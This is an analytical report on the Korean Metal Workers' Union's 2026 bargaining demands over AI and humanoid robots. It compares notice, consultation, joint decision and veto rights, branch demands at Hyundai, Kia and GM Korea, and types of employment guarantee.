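# The Korean Metal Workers' Union and Bargaining over AI in 2026

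## The vote of March 2026 and the union that took it

The Korean Metal Workers' Union (KMWU) is an industrial union of about 180,000 workers in South Korea's car, shipbuilding, steel and other metal industries. Each spring it opens a bargaining round with employers over wages and the collective agreement, the binding contract on pay and working conditions. In March 2026 the union made the introduction of artificial intelligence a core item of that year's round. Earlier in the year, Hyundai Motor Group had shown a production-ready humanoid robot, Atlas, and announced that it would use such robots on its assembly lines.

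The union's 61st Regular Delegates Assembly met on 3 March 2026. A week later the Yellow Envelope Act, an amendment to Korea's trade union law, came into force and made it possible for subcontracted workers to bargain with the companies that control their working conditions. *Korea*, a report by IndustriALL, the global federation of mining, energy and manufacturing unions, lists four priorities from the assembly. The delegates wanted to campaign against a rule that makes all unions at a workplace choose one bargaining representative, organise joint bargaining along subcontracting chains, win first settlements that could serve as precedents, and press for a national dialogue on bargaining with several employers at once. AI is not among the four priorities, and the report gives no vote count.

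What ties the AI demands to the assembly is the union's usual procedure, together with the dates. 박 (2025), in *금속산업 노사관계 실태 분석 및 평가*, a review of labour relations in the metal industries, takes the union's list of demands for 2024 from the papers of a delegates' assembly held that year. On 12 March 2026, nine days after the delegates met, Asia Business Daily's *Mass Requests for Collective Bargaining Over 'Managerial Decisions' Threaten Physical AI, M&A* reported that the union had chosen AI and a later retirement age as core items of the round. By June the AI demands amounted to the following:

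- notice to the union before a company brings AI into work processes or personnel management;
- a joint assessment by union and management, on request, of what the system will do to jobs and working conditions;
- disclosure of the data and algorithms behind personnel decisions that use AI;
- a guarantee that AI will not fully replace human judgement or secretly monitor workers without their consent;
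- employment guarantees for workers at car factories that are bringing in robots and AI.

Only notice and joint assessment appear in the March report. The items on data, human judgement and monitoring come from model clauses that the union was still drafting in April, when its chair described them to The Korea Times in *Korea's largest industrial union criticizes employers for shutting workers out*. The employment guarantee for car workers was in the union's statement of 10 June, which Kim reported for Reuters in *South Korea's metal workers' union plans to strike on July 15*. So the demand of early March was mainly about procedure, and the union spelled out the protections it wanted from that procedure over the next three months.

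The chair, Park Sang-man, is a former Hyundai Motor shop-floor worker who began a three-year term in January 2026. He told The Korea Times that he wanted AI safeguards in collective agreements across the union's sectors and a legal right for unions to consent to or veto important AI deployments. He said companies had introduced earlier waves of automation through negotiations at each plant and joint safety measures, but were now bypassing that custom. "We are not against technology," he said, though in the same interview he said a Luddite-style movement might be needed if companies pushed ahead alone. He was responding to President Lee Jae Myung, who had compared union resistance to Atlas with nineteenth-century machine-breaking.

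### The union and its confederation

The KMWU dates from February 2001. It had 183,631 members in 2023, according to official figures cited by 박. Its rival in the same industries, the Federation of Korean Metalworkers' Trade Unions, had 176,904. The federation leaves nearly all bargaining to its member unions, which are separate company unions, most of them at small and medium-sized firms. The KMWU is a single union with branches, and it bargains in its own name.

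Newspapers and 박 call the KMWU the country's largest industrial union. The 2023 figures compare only metal unions and show that it is the largest of them. They do not show whether it is larger than the public-service and transport union in its own confederation, which also organises across industries and is the most likely other candidate. "The largest industrial union in manufacturing" is therefore the safer description.

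The KMWU belongs to the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions (KCTU), which has its own AI response team. The KCTU had 1,078,582 members at the end of 2024, against 1,202,389 for the Federation of Korean Trade Unions, the country's other national confederation, according to *최근 노동조합 조직현황의 변화 추이와 시사점* (2026), a statistical note on union membership. In 2023, about one in six KCTU members belonged to the KMWU. About 92 per cent of KCTU members are in unions that reach beyond a single company, compared with 43 per cent in the other confederation. An industry-wide demand is more useful to a confederation of such unions because they can take it to many employers.

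Both confederations were smaller in 2024 than in 2021. The KCTU lost 133,957 members, or 11 per cent, including the KMWU's chapter at the steelmaker POSCO, which left in June 2023. Only 13 per cent of Korean workers eligible to join a union belong to one.

The confederation and the government opened a joint consultative body to discuss AI on 11 February, before the metal workers' assembly met (Jung, 2026, *Labor, gov't launch consultative body as concerns rise over AI*). On 20 March, after the assembly, the American technology-policy think tank ITIF (2026) criticised the confederation's digital policy. It accepted that Korea needs safeguards on workplace surveillance and AI-based evaluation, but warned against "a de facto permission structure around adoption". The same objection applies to the metal workers' demands, and more strongly to a right of consent than to a duty to give notice.

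Most KMWU members belong to regional branches, which are divided into workplace chapters. Members at six large employers instead have their own company branches: Hyundai Motor, Kia, GM Korea, KG Mobility, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the parts maker Mando. The unions at the steelmaker Hyundai Steel and the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean are chapters of regional branches. Together, these branches and chapters cover most of the big employers in cars, steel and shipbuilding. The large gap is in semiconductors, where the chipmaker unions that belong to a metal organisation are affiliated with the rival federation.

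The union also has members among subcontracted workers, whose share of the workforce varies widely by industry. In 2024, by 박's count, subcontracted and other indirectly employed workers made up 7.1 per cent of the workforce at the five carmakers, 44.6 per cent at the two big steelmakers and 63 per cent at the three big shipbuilders. At Hanwha Ocean they were 19,180 of 28,144 workers. These workers have a direct stake in the AI demands. In Hyundai's demonstration of Atlas, the robot took parts from a rack and packed them into kits for the assembly line, which Park Sang-man said was exactly the work that many Hyundai subcontractors do. An agreement between Hyundai and its own employees would not ordinarily cover them, because they work for other firms.

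### How a demand becomes a clause

The KMWU bargains at three levels. It first holds central talks with the Korean Metal Industry Employers' Association, which obtained its government permit in April 2006 for these talks and was the first employers' association of its kind in Korea. Regional branches then negotiate with groups of local employers, and talks at single workplaces follow. Each level has its own demands, and a few demands are made at all three.

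Central talks are orderly. In 2024 they opened on 16 April and reached a provisional agreement at the eleventh session, on 16 July. Members at the participating workplaces then approved it by majority vote. The agreement covered all five of the union's central demands, including a minimum wage for the metal industry and a ban on discrimination against migrant workers. Two others, a joint declaration on good jobs and a joint appeal to the government about paid time off for union work, required less of employers.

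The agreement binds few employers, however. The association had 68 member companies in the 2024 talks, half of them in Gyeongju, Daegu and South Chungcheong Province. 박 estimates that 18,773 KMWU members, about a tenth of the union, worked at these companies. Hyundai and Kia are not among the 68. The company branches exist because their employers stay out of industry-level bargaining and in practice negotiate company by company. Even if the association accepted every AI demand of 2026, the agreement would not bind the carmakers that plan to use humanoid robots.

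A union-wide demand reaches workplaces outside the central talks through a common list, on which the union marks each item as required or recommended. In 2024 an agreement on industrial change was required, and linking retirement to the state pension was recommended. Each branch then decides its own demands. Delegates of the Hyundai branch did so on 16 April 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Union Demands Even Larger Performance Bonus Than Samsung Union* (2026). They adopted the union's exact figure for the basic raise and added demands of their own, including a bonus of 30 per cent of net profit that workers at partner companies would share.

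The AI demand changed more when the branches took it to their companies. Kia's branch asked for a clause obliging the company to guarantee total employment whenever it introduces new technology, machinery or projects, according to Kim (2026) in *Kia Union Demands Job Guarantees Amid AI, Robotics Push*. The GM Korea branch stayed closer to the union's procedural wording. It wanted union and management to decide jointly on the use of AI, and a new committee to oversee automation at suppliers, Kwon (2026) reported in June in *GM Korea union puts brakes on AI adoption, raising productivity concerns*. At Hyundai, the two sides openly disagreed over AI and jobs by their eighth session, according to Herald Business' *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks*. The branch insisted that the company must not use AI to replace workers.

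A demand can fail at this stage without anyone formally refusing it. In 2024 the union adopted a required demand for all carmakers and parts makers on climate justice and a "just transition" in the supply chain. Korean law defines a just transition as one that protects the workers and regions that stand to lose from the move to a carbon-neutral economy and shares the burden. The union and its Hyundai and Kia branches stressed the companies' responsibility for their suppliers, but 박 found that the subject played no major part in the big carmakers' negotiations that year.

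The members must approve any deal by vote. In 2024 workers at four of the five carmakers, all except Hyundai, rejected the first deal and accepted a second one with more money. At the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, 39.46 per cent of voters accepted the first deal in November 2024 and 59.17 per cent accepted the second, which had a higher basic raise and a larger one-off payment. AI decided none of these votes, but they suggest that a branch negotiator who has to choose between a clause on new technology and a better pay offer has good reason to take the pay.

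### The other demands of 2026

On pay, the traditional subject of the bargaining round, the union asked for a raise of 149,600 won a month (about 98 US dollars) in basic pay for every worker, regardless of grade. This was in line with recent years. The union had asked for 159,800 won in 2024, and in 2025 the Hyundai branch, following the union's guideline, asked for 141,300 won, as Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Begins Wage Talks* reported.

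The union also wanted a minimum wage for the metal industry of 2,608,040 won a month, or 1,716 dollars, according to IndustriALL's *KMWU strike over subcontracted workers' bargaining rights* (2026). The central talks of 2024 had set the 2025 minimum at 2,293,900 won a month or 10,150 won an hour, whichever was higher. Those two figures imply 226 paid hours a month, so the 2026 demand comes to 11,540 won an hour, almost 14 per cent above the 2025 rate. The central talks matter most for this demand because the association's members are the employers who apply the industry minimum.

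The demand for a later retirement age had been growing for some years. In 2024 it was only a recommended item. A year later the Hyundai branch asked the company to raise the age from 60 to as much as 64, so that workers would stay until the year before their state pension begins. By March 2026 the demand was at the top of the union's agenda, along with AI. Each demand makes the other more expensive for employers, because an employer who accepted both would keep older workers longer and could not use new machines to cut jobs.

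The remaining demands concerned who takes part in bargaining. The union wanted to revive industry-wide bargaining, which would bring more employers into talks that now cover a tenth of its members. It also wanted principal employers, companies that control the working conditions of subcontracted workers without having hired them, to negotiate with those workers. As soon as the amended law took effect on 10 March, more than 20,000 subcontracted workers in the union sent bargaining demands to 18 such companies, according to IndustriALL. Asia Business Daily counted 16 companies. Both sources name Hyundai Motor and HD Hyundai Heavy Industries.

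Accounts differ on how much weight AI carried within this list. IndustriALL presented the union's July strike as a fight for subcontracted workers and listed AI-related protections alongside the revival of industry-wide bargaining. Korean business reporting put AI and robots first. 이데일리's *총파업 불 지피는 완성차 노조…"로봇 도입에 고용 보장하라"* (2026), on the 10 June rally where the union announced the strike, listed AI-related job guarantees first and talks with principal employers second. Reuters used the same order. The union pursued both demands together, and neither the assembly's four priorities nor the June statement supports describing the 2026 dispute as one over AI alone.

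### Earlier demands on automation and industrial change

The KMWU had been bargaining over industrial change for five years by then. In 2021 it signed an industrial-transition agreement, the first industry-wide one between a Korean union and employers, and 박 notes that the subject has been on its list of demands ever since. In 2024 the union was still asking individual workplaces to sign such agreements. Its yearly demands in that period grew mainly out of climate policy and concerned what would happen to engine and parts workers, and to suppliers, as industry cut its carbon emissions. No item on the 2024 list names AI.

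AI was a bargaining issue at a single company before it became a union-wide one. In the 2025 round, the Kia branch demanded an "AI Committee" and measures to stop AI from taking jobs, as Asia Business Daily's *Opposing AI Adoption While Demanding Shorter Working Hours?* reported. Critics in the article argued that the branch could not both oppose AI and demand shorter hours, because a company whose employees work less needs robots to maintain its output. This objection has some force against a refusal of automation, but less against a committee, which could approve robots as well as reject them.

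The union's 2026 demand was new in several ways. The union asked for notice and joint assessment as a general rule, whereas Kia's branch had asked for a committee at one carmaker. It also included AI in personnel management, so the demand covers software that ranks or assesses employees as well as machines that move parts. The law on bargaining was changing at the same time, so business groups took the demand more seriously than they had taken the agreements on industrial change. Within days, Asia Business Daily warned that the demand would disrupt Hyundai's plans for Atlas and the use of welding robots in shipyards.

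이 (2026), in *완성차 하투, 임금보다 '미래 일감' 요구…AI·로봇이 바꾼 노사협상*, a news report on the carmakers' summer disputes, described a shift from clashes over raises and bonuses to demands about jobs after automation. The unions did add those demands, but the Hyundai branch still wanted nearly a third of the company's net profit for bonuses. The new demands also went beyond factory work. GM Korea had been using Glean, an AI agent for office work, since 2025, and its introduction was part of the background to the GM Korea branch's request in June for a joint say over AI.

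## Notice, joint assessment and consent

In its June talks with management, the GM Korea branch said the company needed the union's agreement before office staff could use the AI agent Glean. It also said that management had to explain its plans and consult the union before bringing in AI, Kwon reported. A right to consultation is weaker than a right to agreement, because an employer can consult the union and still go ahead over its objections. In Korean the two words differ by one syllable, *hyeobui* for consultation and *habui* for agreement, so a small change of wording can make a clause on new technology much stronger or weaker.

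### Four degrees of say

The right to information is the weakest, because the employer only has to tell the union what it plans to do and when. This gives the union time to prepare its members or to raise the matter in the next bargaining round.

Consultation requires the employer to ask for the union's view while the plan can still change. In stricter versions, the employer must also reply with reasons, but in either case the employer makes the decision.

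Under joint decision, the union and management decide together whether to use the technology and on what terms, so the employer cannot act alone. Because they may fail to agree, a workable clause also includes a way to resolve deadlock, such as referral to an arbitrator.

A veto lets the union stop a plan that management drew up alone. As with joint decision, the employer cannot override a refusal, but a union with a veto has no duty to help design an alternative or take the dispute to an arbitrator. If the union stays silent, the employer can go ahead under a veto but must wait for an answer where consent is required.

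Most of the union-wide demands of 2026 amount to requests for information or consultation. Some branches have asked for more, as has the union's chair, Park Sang-man, in his longer-term plans.

| Demand | Who made it | Degree of say |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before AI enters work processes or personnel management | Whole union | Information |
| Joint impact assessment on request | Whole union | Consultation, based on a shared study |
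| Disclosure of data and algorithms behind personnel decisions | Whole union | Information |
| No full replacement of human judgement, no secret monitoring | Whole union | None: a fixed limit on how the employer uses AI |
| Employment guarantee | Whole union, Kia branch | None: a fixed limit on what AI may do to jobs |
| Agreement before office staff use Glean | GM Korea branch | Joint decision |
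| Committee on automation at suppliers | GM Korea branch | Consultation |
| No Atlas robots on production lines without workers' approval | Hyundai branch | Consent |
| Legal right to consent to or veto important deployments | Park | Consent or veto |

The committee that the GM Korea branch wants would meet twice a year to discuss matters such as a General Motors index that scores suppliers on how far they have automated production. Its members would include management and workers from GM Korea and from the suppliers, as well as local governments and consumers. A committee that large, meeting that rarely, could debate the direction of automation but could hardly approve individual machines.

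In March, according to Asia Business Daily, the Hyundai and Kia unions wanted the group to suspend every automation plan that came without job security and to abandon the plan for Atlas altogether. By the summer strikes, the Hyundai branch was saying that Atlas should not enter production lines without workers' prior approval, according to Humanoid Guide's *Hyundai Atlas strike puts humanoid deployment into labor talks*. The exact wording is uncertain because Humanoid Guide, a trade site, was summarizing a Wall Street Journal story it got through the Times of India. If the summary is right, the branch had moved from rejecting the robot to setting terms for accepting it, since workers can give their approval in return for something.

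### The draft clauses, step by step

The union's model clauses start with a broad duty to give notice, which covers welding robots, programs that draw up shift rosters, and probably AI assistants that search company files. Park's Korea Times outline of the drafts does not define AI. Without a definition, the two sides could disagree over whether a company must give notice when a supplier adds AI functions to software already in use.

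The outline also does not specify the timing. "In advance" could mean before management approves the budget, before it signs a contract with the supplier, or a week before the machines arrive. If the company gives notice very early, it may have little information to share. If it waits until after signing the contract, the union can influence the staffing plan but probably not the choice of machine.

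A joint assessment follows the notice only if the union requests one. This keeps the procedure light, since the union can skip the assessment for a harmless search tool and request one for a new robot line. But a small workplace chapter with no technical staff must decide from the notice alone whether to request an assessment.

Union and management jointly study the effects on jobs and working conditions. In Kwon's account of the common demand, the study takes place before the system is introduced. Park's outline does not cover how many people each side appoints, whether they can call in an outside expert, who pays for one, or how long the study may take.

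The assessors would also need information. The duty of disclosure in the drafts covers personnel decisions, and Park mentioned no similar duty for machines. To assess a robot, the union would want to know which tasks it takes over, how fast it works, what safety tests it has passed and how many people management expects to need afterwards. An employer could take part in a joint assessment but keep its staffing plan private, and the union would then lack the information that matters most to it.

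The largest gap in the outline is the lack of a procedure for disagreement. The two sides might dispute the facts, such as how many jobs a system will remove, or accept the facts and draw different conclusions. The outline also leaves open whether installation must wait for the study to finish. If the company can install the system in the meantime, the union has consultation at best. If the company must wait and there is no deadline, the union can block the system by not finishing the study, which gives it a veto in practice. A fixed period, say sixty days, would prevent both outcomes. Until the clauses contain one, employers have some reason to read the demand as requiring the union's permission, and the union has some reason to fear that an assessment will change nothing.

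### The robot cart

Park described a logistics centre attached to one of Korea's biggest car plants, where a robot cart follows a digital map to fetch parts that a worker used to haul by hand. According to Park, nobody negotiated the change. Park did not name the plant, and the company's side is not on record. The cart is still a good test case because it is a simple machine with a clear effect on the job.

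With a right to information, the union learns before the carts arrive how many are coming, which routes they will take and when they will start. The haulers still lose the task, but they have some weeks to ask for other posts, and the union can raise the matter with management before the work is gone.

Under consultation with a joint assessment, the two sides count the trips the haulers make, list the jobs they could move to and check where carts and people would cross paths. They might also ask whether faster deliveries will speed up work at the assembly stations. If the union then proposes that the carts take only the heaviest loads in the first year, management must consider the proposal but can turn it down.

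Under joint decision, the company could not start using the carts until both sides had signed an agreement. The company would probably have to offer something in return, perhaps a slower introduction or a promise that the haulers can move to other work at the same pay. If the talks failed, an arbitrator could impose terms, and the carts might be introduced despite the union's objection.

If the union had a veto, it could refuse, and people would go on pushing carts by hand. It could also threaten refusal to win the same concessions as under joint decision, with more leverage because no arbitrator could overrule it. The company might respond by moving the logistics work to a contractor whose staff the veto did not cover.

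That last possibility raises a difficulty with all four rights, because subcontractors do much of the work around Korean car plants. If another firm employed the haulers and the plant's own branch held the right, the haulers would have the most to lose but would depend on the branch to use the right for them. The branch might accept the carts in exchange for better terms for its own members. Giving the right to the workers who do the affected task, whoever employs them, would avoid this, but the car company would then have to deal with the subcontractor's union.

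### Consent as a legal right

A clause in a collective agreement binds only the employers who sign it. The legal right that Park wants could also cover carmakers that stay out of the union's central talks, and employers where the union is weak or no union bargains over AI. It would be a large change. Drawing on the labour ministry's September guideline, the lawyer 김 (2026) explains in *AI 도입, 노조와 어디까지 교섭해야 하나* that employers do not currently have to bargain over the decision to adopt AI itself.

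The union sought something similar in 2021, when it asked the government for a law responding to technological change and the climate crisis. The bill would have set up industrial-transition committees and introduced joint decision-making by labour and management. The union's public petition for it lapsed because it did not reach the required 100,000 signatures. In *금속산업의 노사관계 평가와 전망*, a review of that year's bargaining for a Korea Labor Institute journal, 유 (2022) took this as a sign that the proposal had persuaded neither the public nor the union's own members. The union had about 190,000 members at the time, so a little over half of them could have reached the threshold by themselves.

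Humanoid robots may have made the subject more pressing for members since then, but a new bill would still have to define an important deployment. Legislators could define it by the number of workers affected, the size of the investment, or whether the system helps decide pay, promotion or dismissal. An investment threshold would exclude cheap software that ranks employees, and a threshold based on the number of workers affected would exclude the robot cart, at least when the first one arrives.

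### The case for consent

Park has not made a formal argument for consent, but one can be pieced together from what he and others have said. AI changes working conditions, and its effects are hard to undo once the equipment is in place. Management, left alone, will favour productivity over workers. Workers therefore need the power to refuse before the equipment arrives, because complaining afterwards is too late and management will not give way to persuasion.

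AI plainly changes working conditions in the case of the cart and any robot that packs parts, but this is less obvious for Glean. GM Korea says its staff use the agent only for office support, such as searching internal information, and that it has no plans to replace production workers with AI. The branch worries that the company might later use the agent to evaluate workers, analyse their productivity or gather information on them. Both can be right, because the same software can serve both purposes. This is a good reason to assess each use, and to reassess it when it changes, but a weaker reason to require consent for every system labelled AI.

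The claim that the effects are hard to undo is truer of jobs than of machines. A company can take a cart off the floor and delete its map in an afternoon, but by then the hauler may have moved to another post or left, and the company may have planned its staffing around the smaller number. The union also loses bargaining power, because a strike would hurt the employer less once robots do part of the work. Larger installations are harder to reverse because management will not want to write off the money spent rebuilding a line around humanoid robots. Software is the easiest to switch off, but doing so does not restore a promotion that someone missed because of an algorithm's ranking. These are reasons to involve workers early. A trial period, with a date on which the two sides must review the system and can withdraw it, would meet part of the concern without a veto.

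Park said that "capital will always try to focus AI on boosting productivity". No one disputes that motive at GM Korea, which brought in Glean on instructions from its American headquarters to raise productivity. Park would like AI and robots to start with the most dangerous tasks, such as underwater work in shipyards and firefighting. But "always" is too strong, because employers can have their own reasons to automate those tasks, from insurance costs to the difficulty of hiring. A milder version of the claim has wide support. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) quotes a 2025 panel of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which concluded that the outcome for workers depends on the law and the bargaining arrangements around AI, and declined to assume that the market alone would produce desirable results.

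Another argument concerns risk. In *'우리 목소리 들어달라'는 AI 도입 기업들, 노동자 목소리부터 들어라*, a column on the news site Pressian, the labour researcher 오 (2026) argues that workers are the ones who make AI run and carry the risk of doing so. In an earlier column in the series, 오 wrote that workers are not beta testers of new technology. If a robot fails in its first months, the people beside it are the most likely to suffer. This argument does not depend on management's motives. It is also narrower, because it supports a right to refuse unsafe or untested equipment, but not equipment that works well and needs fewer people.

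Someone could accept all of these claims and still not support requiring workers' consent. The claims show that workers need an early say with some force behind it, which joint decision with an arbitrator would provide. The case for a veto also depends on weaker rights not working. The robot cart cannot be evidence of that, because by Park's account the workers had no say at all. The union also has not yet tested notice and joint assessment for AI on any scale.

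### The employers' objections

Employers' main complaint is delay. Asia Business Daily expected notice and assessment to disrupt the introduction of Atlas, and industry observers told Kwon that the GM Korea branch could make the company fall behind in productivity. Neither gave an example of an actual delay. When the branch made its demand, Glean was already in use at GM Korea and an 880 billion won (572 million US dollars) modernisation of the company's plants was under way. The draft clauses have no deadline, and the length of any delay would depend mostly on whether one is added.

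The union can answer that skipping negotiation also causes delays. The clearest support comes from talks at the US health-care organisation Kaiser Permanente, where, according to Kochan and colleagues, both management and labour recognised that leaving workers out often leads to the delays and failed introductions that managers want to avoid. This is the judgement of experienced negotiators, not a measurement, and a hospital's technology projects differ from a car plant's. Still, it makes the idea that companies must choose between speed and participation less convincing.

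The broader worry is competitiveness. An official at a carmaker told Kwon that production costs in Korea had already risen sharply compared with other countries, and that Korea would become a less attractive place to build cars if union opposition held back automation. The threat is real with multinationals such as GM, which can give the next model to a plant elsewhere. Park answers that Korea already has the highest density of industrial robots in the world, which he puts at 1,000 to 1,200 per 10,000 manufacturing workers, citing the International Federation of Robotics. Strong metal unions have evidently not kept robots out of the country. But the figure covers all of manufacturing, and it doesn't show whether unionised car plants automated more slowly than they would have without a union, or what would have happened if the union had held a veto.

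The country's main employers' group has spoken in more general terms. Sohn Kyung-shik, chairman of the Korea Enterprises Federation, told the International Labour Conference in Geneva on 10 June that AI required cooperative labour relations, more flexible labour rules and more vocational training (Nam, 2026, *KEF chairman urges cooperative labor relations in AI transformation at ILO*). He asked companies to make every effort to protect jobs and unions to refrain from excessive demands, by which he meant bonuses. His position does not rule out notice or a joint study, but a veto would be hard to reconcile with his call for flexibility.

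Secrecy is a more practical problem. A company that tells its union about a robot purchase before signing the contract reveals part of its investment plans, and the news may reach competitors or weaken its bargaining position with the supplier. Some plans also affect share prices. Park believes that the big car groups are preparing to sell subsidiaries to pay for AI, and a listed company could not safely discuss such a sale with thousands of members. A small committee bound by confidentiality could receive the information instead. That would protect the company, but the union's representatives would know of a threat to their members' jobs and be unable to warn them.

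Park also replies that companies used to negotiate automation plant by plant and have only now stopped doing so. Hyundai, for example, obtained the union's consent to introduce its "One-Kit" production method, which simplified assembly, even though both sides knew it would reduce jobs. Woo and Kim reported in *Survival Crisis Halts 'Solo Labor Row'* that the union put agreement on natural attrition and reassignment ahead of wage increases. So a union with real influence over the decision accepted a labour-saving change and used that influence to shape how the jobs would be lost.

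One example does not establish a custom, and the union's own earlier analysis is evidence against one. In 2021, by 유's account, the KMWU said that business and government were restructuring industry without the unions and would exclude them even more clearly if it did not act that year. If companies were already shutting unions out in 2021, the practice can hardly have begun with the AI projects of 2026. More probably, strong branches such as Hyundai's have long negotiated over changes to their own assembly lines, while workers in logistics, at suppliers and in smaller plants often had no such talks.

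### What Korean employers have already accepted

The 2021 industrial-transition agreement called for a union-management body in each workplace to draw up and carry out plans for digitalisation, automation, electrification and the climate crisis, according to IndustriALL's *KMWU concludes first industry-level transformation agreement with Korean employers* (2021). The plans had to cover secure employment, training for new technology, safety and human rights, the response to climate change, and fair treatment of suppliers. On paper, this joint decision-making goes further than the notice and assessment that the union asked for in 2026.

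In practice the agreement was much weaker. 유 welcomed it but found its content abstract, and thought that both the central talks and the individual companies would have to fill in the details. Only 84 of the 255 workplaces where the union was negotiating in June 2021 took part in the central talks, so its reach was limited too. The newer demand is lower on the scale but easier to enforce, because it is much easier to tell whether a company gave notice before a robot arrived than whether it planned its industrial transition jointly.

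The clauses under discussion at Kia and Hyundai in 2026 differed in how much say they would give the union over technology. Kim reported that the Kia branch's demands included an employment guarantee. This would give the union no say over the technology, so Kia could introduce robot carts as long as it kept the haulers employed. In early July, the Hyundai branch was close to a special accord under which the company would consult it on the introduction of AI, electric-car plants, in-house battery production and hydrogen fuel cells. 이데일리's headline used the word *hyeobui* (consultation), so the accord as reported promised less than the approval the branch wanted for Atlas. But it covered more subjects, including battery production and fuel cells, which employers usually regard as their own business.

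Kia's wording would help workers whose tasks disappear, but not those whose work becomes faster or more closely monitored. Consultation of the kind discussed at Hyundai could address speed and surveillance, but could still leave management free to cut jobs afterwards.

### Kaiser Permanente: a working procedure

Clauses on AI are still uncommon elsewhere. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025) cites a survey of European service-sector unions in which only about a fifth had an agreement that addressed AI. One of the most detailed procedures so far is in a 2025 agreement on AI between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions. Kaiser Permanente is a not-for-profit American health insurer and hospital operator with more than 240,000 employees, and the Alliance represents about 62,000 of them.

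The two sides prepared for a year. In February 2025 about 300 union leaders and 80 managers met to compare their experiences and worries. A subgroup on AI then spent more than 150 hours in talks, using a method in which each side explains what it needs before anyone proposes a position. Kochan and colleagues, who observed the subgroup, found that its hardest dispute was over when workers should be involved. The unions wanted to take part from the moment someone defined a problem that technology might solve. Management doubted this was feasible, because some plans were confidential and many parts of the organisation made decisions on technology.

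Under the agreement, a task force of five union and five management representatives hears about plans to introduce AI that affect several regions, calls in experts, discusses complaints and makes recommendations. It also covers AI in hiring and performance evaluation. Within departments, the agreement relies on more than 3,500 existing teams of front-line staff and managers who meet regularly to improve their own department's work. It provides training so that these teams can suggest uses for AI, and a shared database so that other regions can see their ideas.

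Of the four degrees, Kaiser's unions obtained information and consultation, in an unusually organised form. The task force can only make recommendations, so a five-to-five split would leave management free to proceed. Still, the procedure fills several gaps in the Korean drafts by providing a standing body with a fixed number of seats, access to expertise, and a place for complaints after a system is in use. It does not settle when workers will be involved, because the negotiators left the task force to work out how to involve them early.

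If the robot cart had come to Kaiser, the workers who push the carts could have proposed it themselves, perhaps for the heaviest loads only, or their team could have pointed out the crossings where it would get in the way, but they could not have stopped it. Staff who trust that they will keep their jobs may accept that, and Kaiser has had a formal partnership with its unions since 1997. Hyundai and its union branch have no comparable partnership, and Korean metal workers have less reason to expect that management will act on what they say in a consultation.

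The study describes how the parties reached the agreement but does not examine whether it has changed any decision about AI. Kochan is also close to his subject, because in 2024, before the talks he observed, he presented the union leaders, and then both sides, with a framework for involving workers in AI decisions. He and his colleagues acknowledge that much remains to be done. In particular, Kaiser still had to make sure that the managers on the task force were the ones who decide what technology to buy.

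## Employment guarantees and the evidence on job losses

An employer can consult the union at every step of introducing a robot and still cut the jobs the robot takes over. The Kia and Hyundai branches therefore asked for an employment guarantee, a clause promising that employees will not lose their jobs to new technology. The term can cover four different promises. One is a promise never to dismiss anyone, which a company can keep even while its workforce shrinks every year.

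### Four promises under one name

Under a no-dismissal promise, the company cannot lay anyone off because of new technology. It can still leave posts empty when people retire or resign, which negotiators call natural attrition.

A headcount promise requires the company to keep its total number of employees from falling. If the promise covers the company as a whole, management can still shrink one plant while expanding another, and if it counts temporary staff, management can replace permanent workers with them.

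A no-transfer promise keeps workers in their current post or plant unless they agree to move, but it does not maintain the number of jobs. It matters most to workers whose task disappears and whose employer offers them a job in a distant city.

Under a replacement promise, the company hires a new worker for each one who retires. This has nearly the same effect as a headcount promise, but the union can check it more easily because it only has to compare retirements with hires. If the clause also requires permanent contracts, the company cannot fill the gaps with temporary staff.

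Suppose a plant has 1,000 workers, 40 retire each year and nobody else leaves. The company brings in robots, promises to dismiss no one and stops hiring, while making the same number of cars throughout. The plant has 960 workers after one year, 800 after five and 600 after ten. By the fifth year, the company makes its cars with 200 fewer people without having broken its promise.

| Promise | Workers after five years | What the company may still do |
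|---|---|---|
| No dismissals | 800 | Leave all 200 posts empty |
| No fall in headcount | 1,000 | Move people between jobs, or use temporary staff if the clause counts them |
| No forced transfer | 800 or fewer | Leave posts empty, and dismiss people unless another clause forbids it |
| Replacement of retirees | 1,000 | Move people between jobs |

At 100 million won a year per worker, a figure the Hyundai branch has used, 200 posts cost 20 billion won (about 13 million US dollars) a year. By the fifth year, a replacement promise would cost an employer that much more annually than a no-dismissal promise. An employer might therefore readily sign a no-dismissal promise but resist a replacement promise.

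The union's demand for a later retirement age could delay the decline in the workforce. If the company raised the age from 60 to 64 all at once and everyone stayed on, nobody would retire for four years. A no-dismissal promise would then keep the plant at 1,000 workers until retirements resumed.

### What the Kia and Hyundai branches asked for

Kia's branch wanted a guarantee of "total employment", which most naturally means a promise about headcount. The wording does not specify the baseline date or whether the total includes subcontracted workers.

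The branch's other demands fit that reading. Kim reported that it wanted Kia to make batteries, motors and reducers for electric cars in Korea because it feared that rising output at overseas plants would reduce jobs at home. It also asked for prior notice of overseas expansion and for board decisions on investment to require the union's agreement. These demands aimed to keep work in Korea, since a company can keep its headcount steady only if it has enough work for everyone. They also go far beyond AI, to decisions that employers regard as their own.

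At Hyundai, the branch demanded "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI", according to Lee (2026) in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*. Lee explained that workers wanted explicit assurances that technology would not lead to job losses or worse conditions. A no-dismissal promise alone could satisfy this demand, but the branch also called for regular hiring to fill natural attrition, as Asia Business Daily reported in April. Financial News' *We Want 30% of Net Profit* (2026) specified that the new staff were to be regular employees.

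That was a change from the branch's earlier practice. When Hyundai introduced its One-Kit production method, the union settled for natural attrition and reassignment, which amounts to a no-dismissal promise. In 2026 it asked the company to fill the posts that attrition would leave vacant.

*현대차 노사, 임단협 장기화 조짐…14차 교섭 '분수령'* (양, 2026) reported that in early July Hyundai and its union were coming closer on wages and bonuses but remained far apart on the retirement age and new hiring. A month later, the union branch was still asking for compulsory prior consultation and guaranteed employment and conditions, according to *현대차 노사, 하계휴가 이후 협상 재개…8월 제시안이 임단협 분수령* (설, 2026). Hyundai's tentative deal of 25 August included 500 production hires over two years, according to *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (뉴스웨이, 2026). Kia's tentative deal of the same day included a joint pledge to work for job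 stability, according to *파업 하루 앞두고"…기아, 6년 연속 무분규 잠정합의* (송, 2026).

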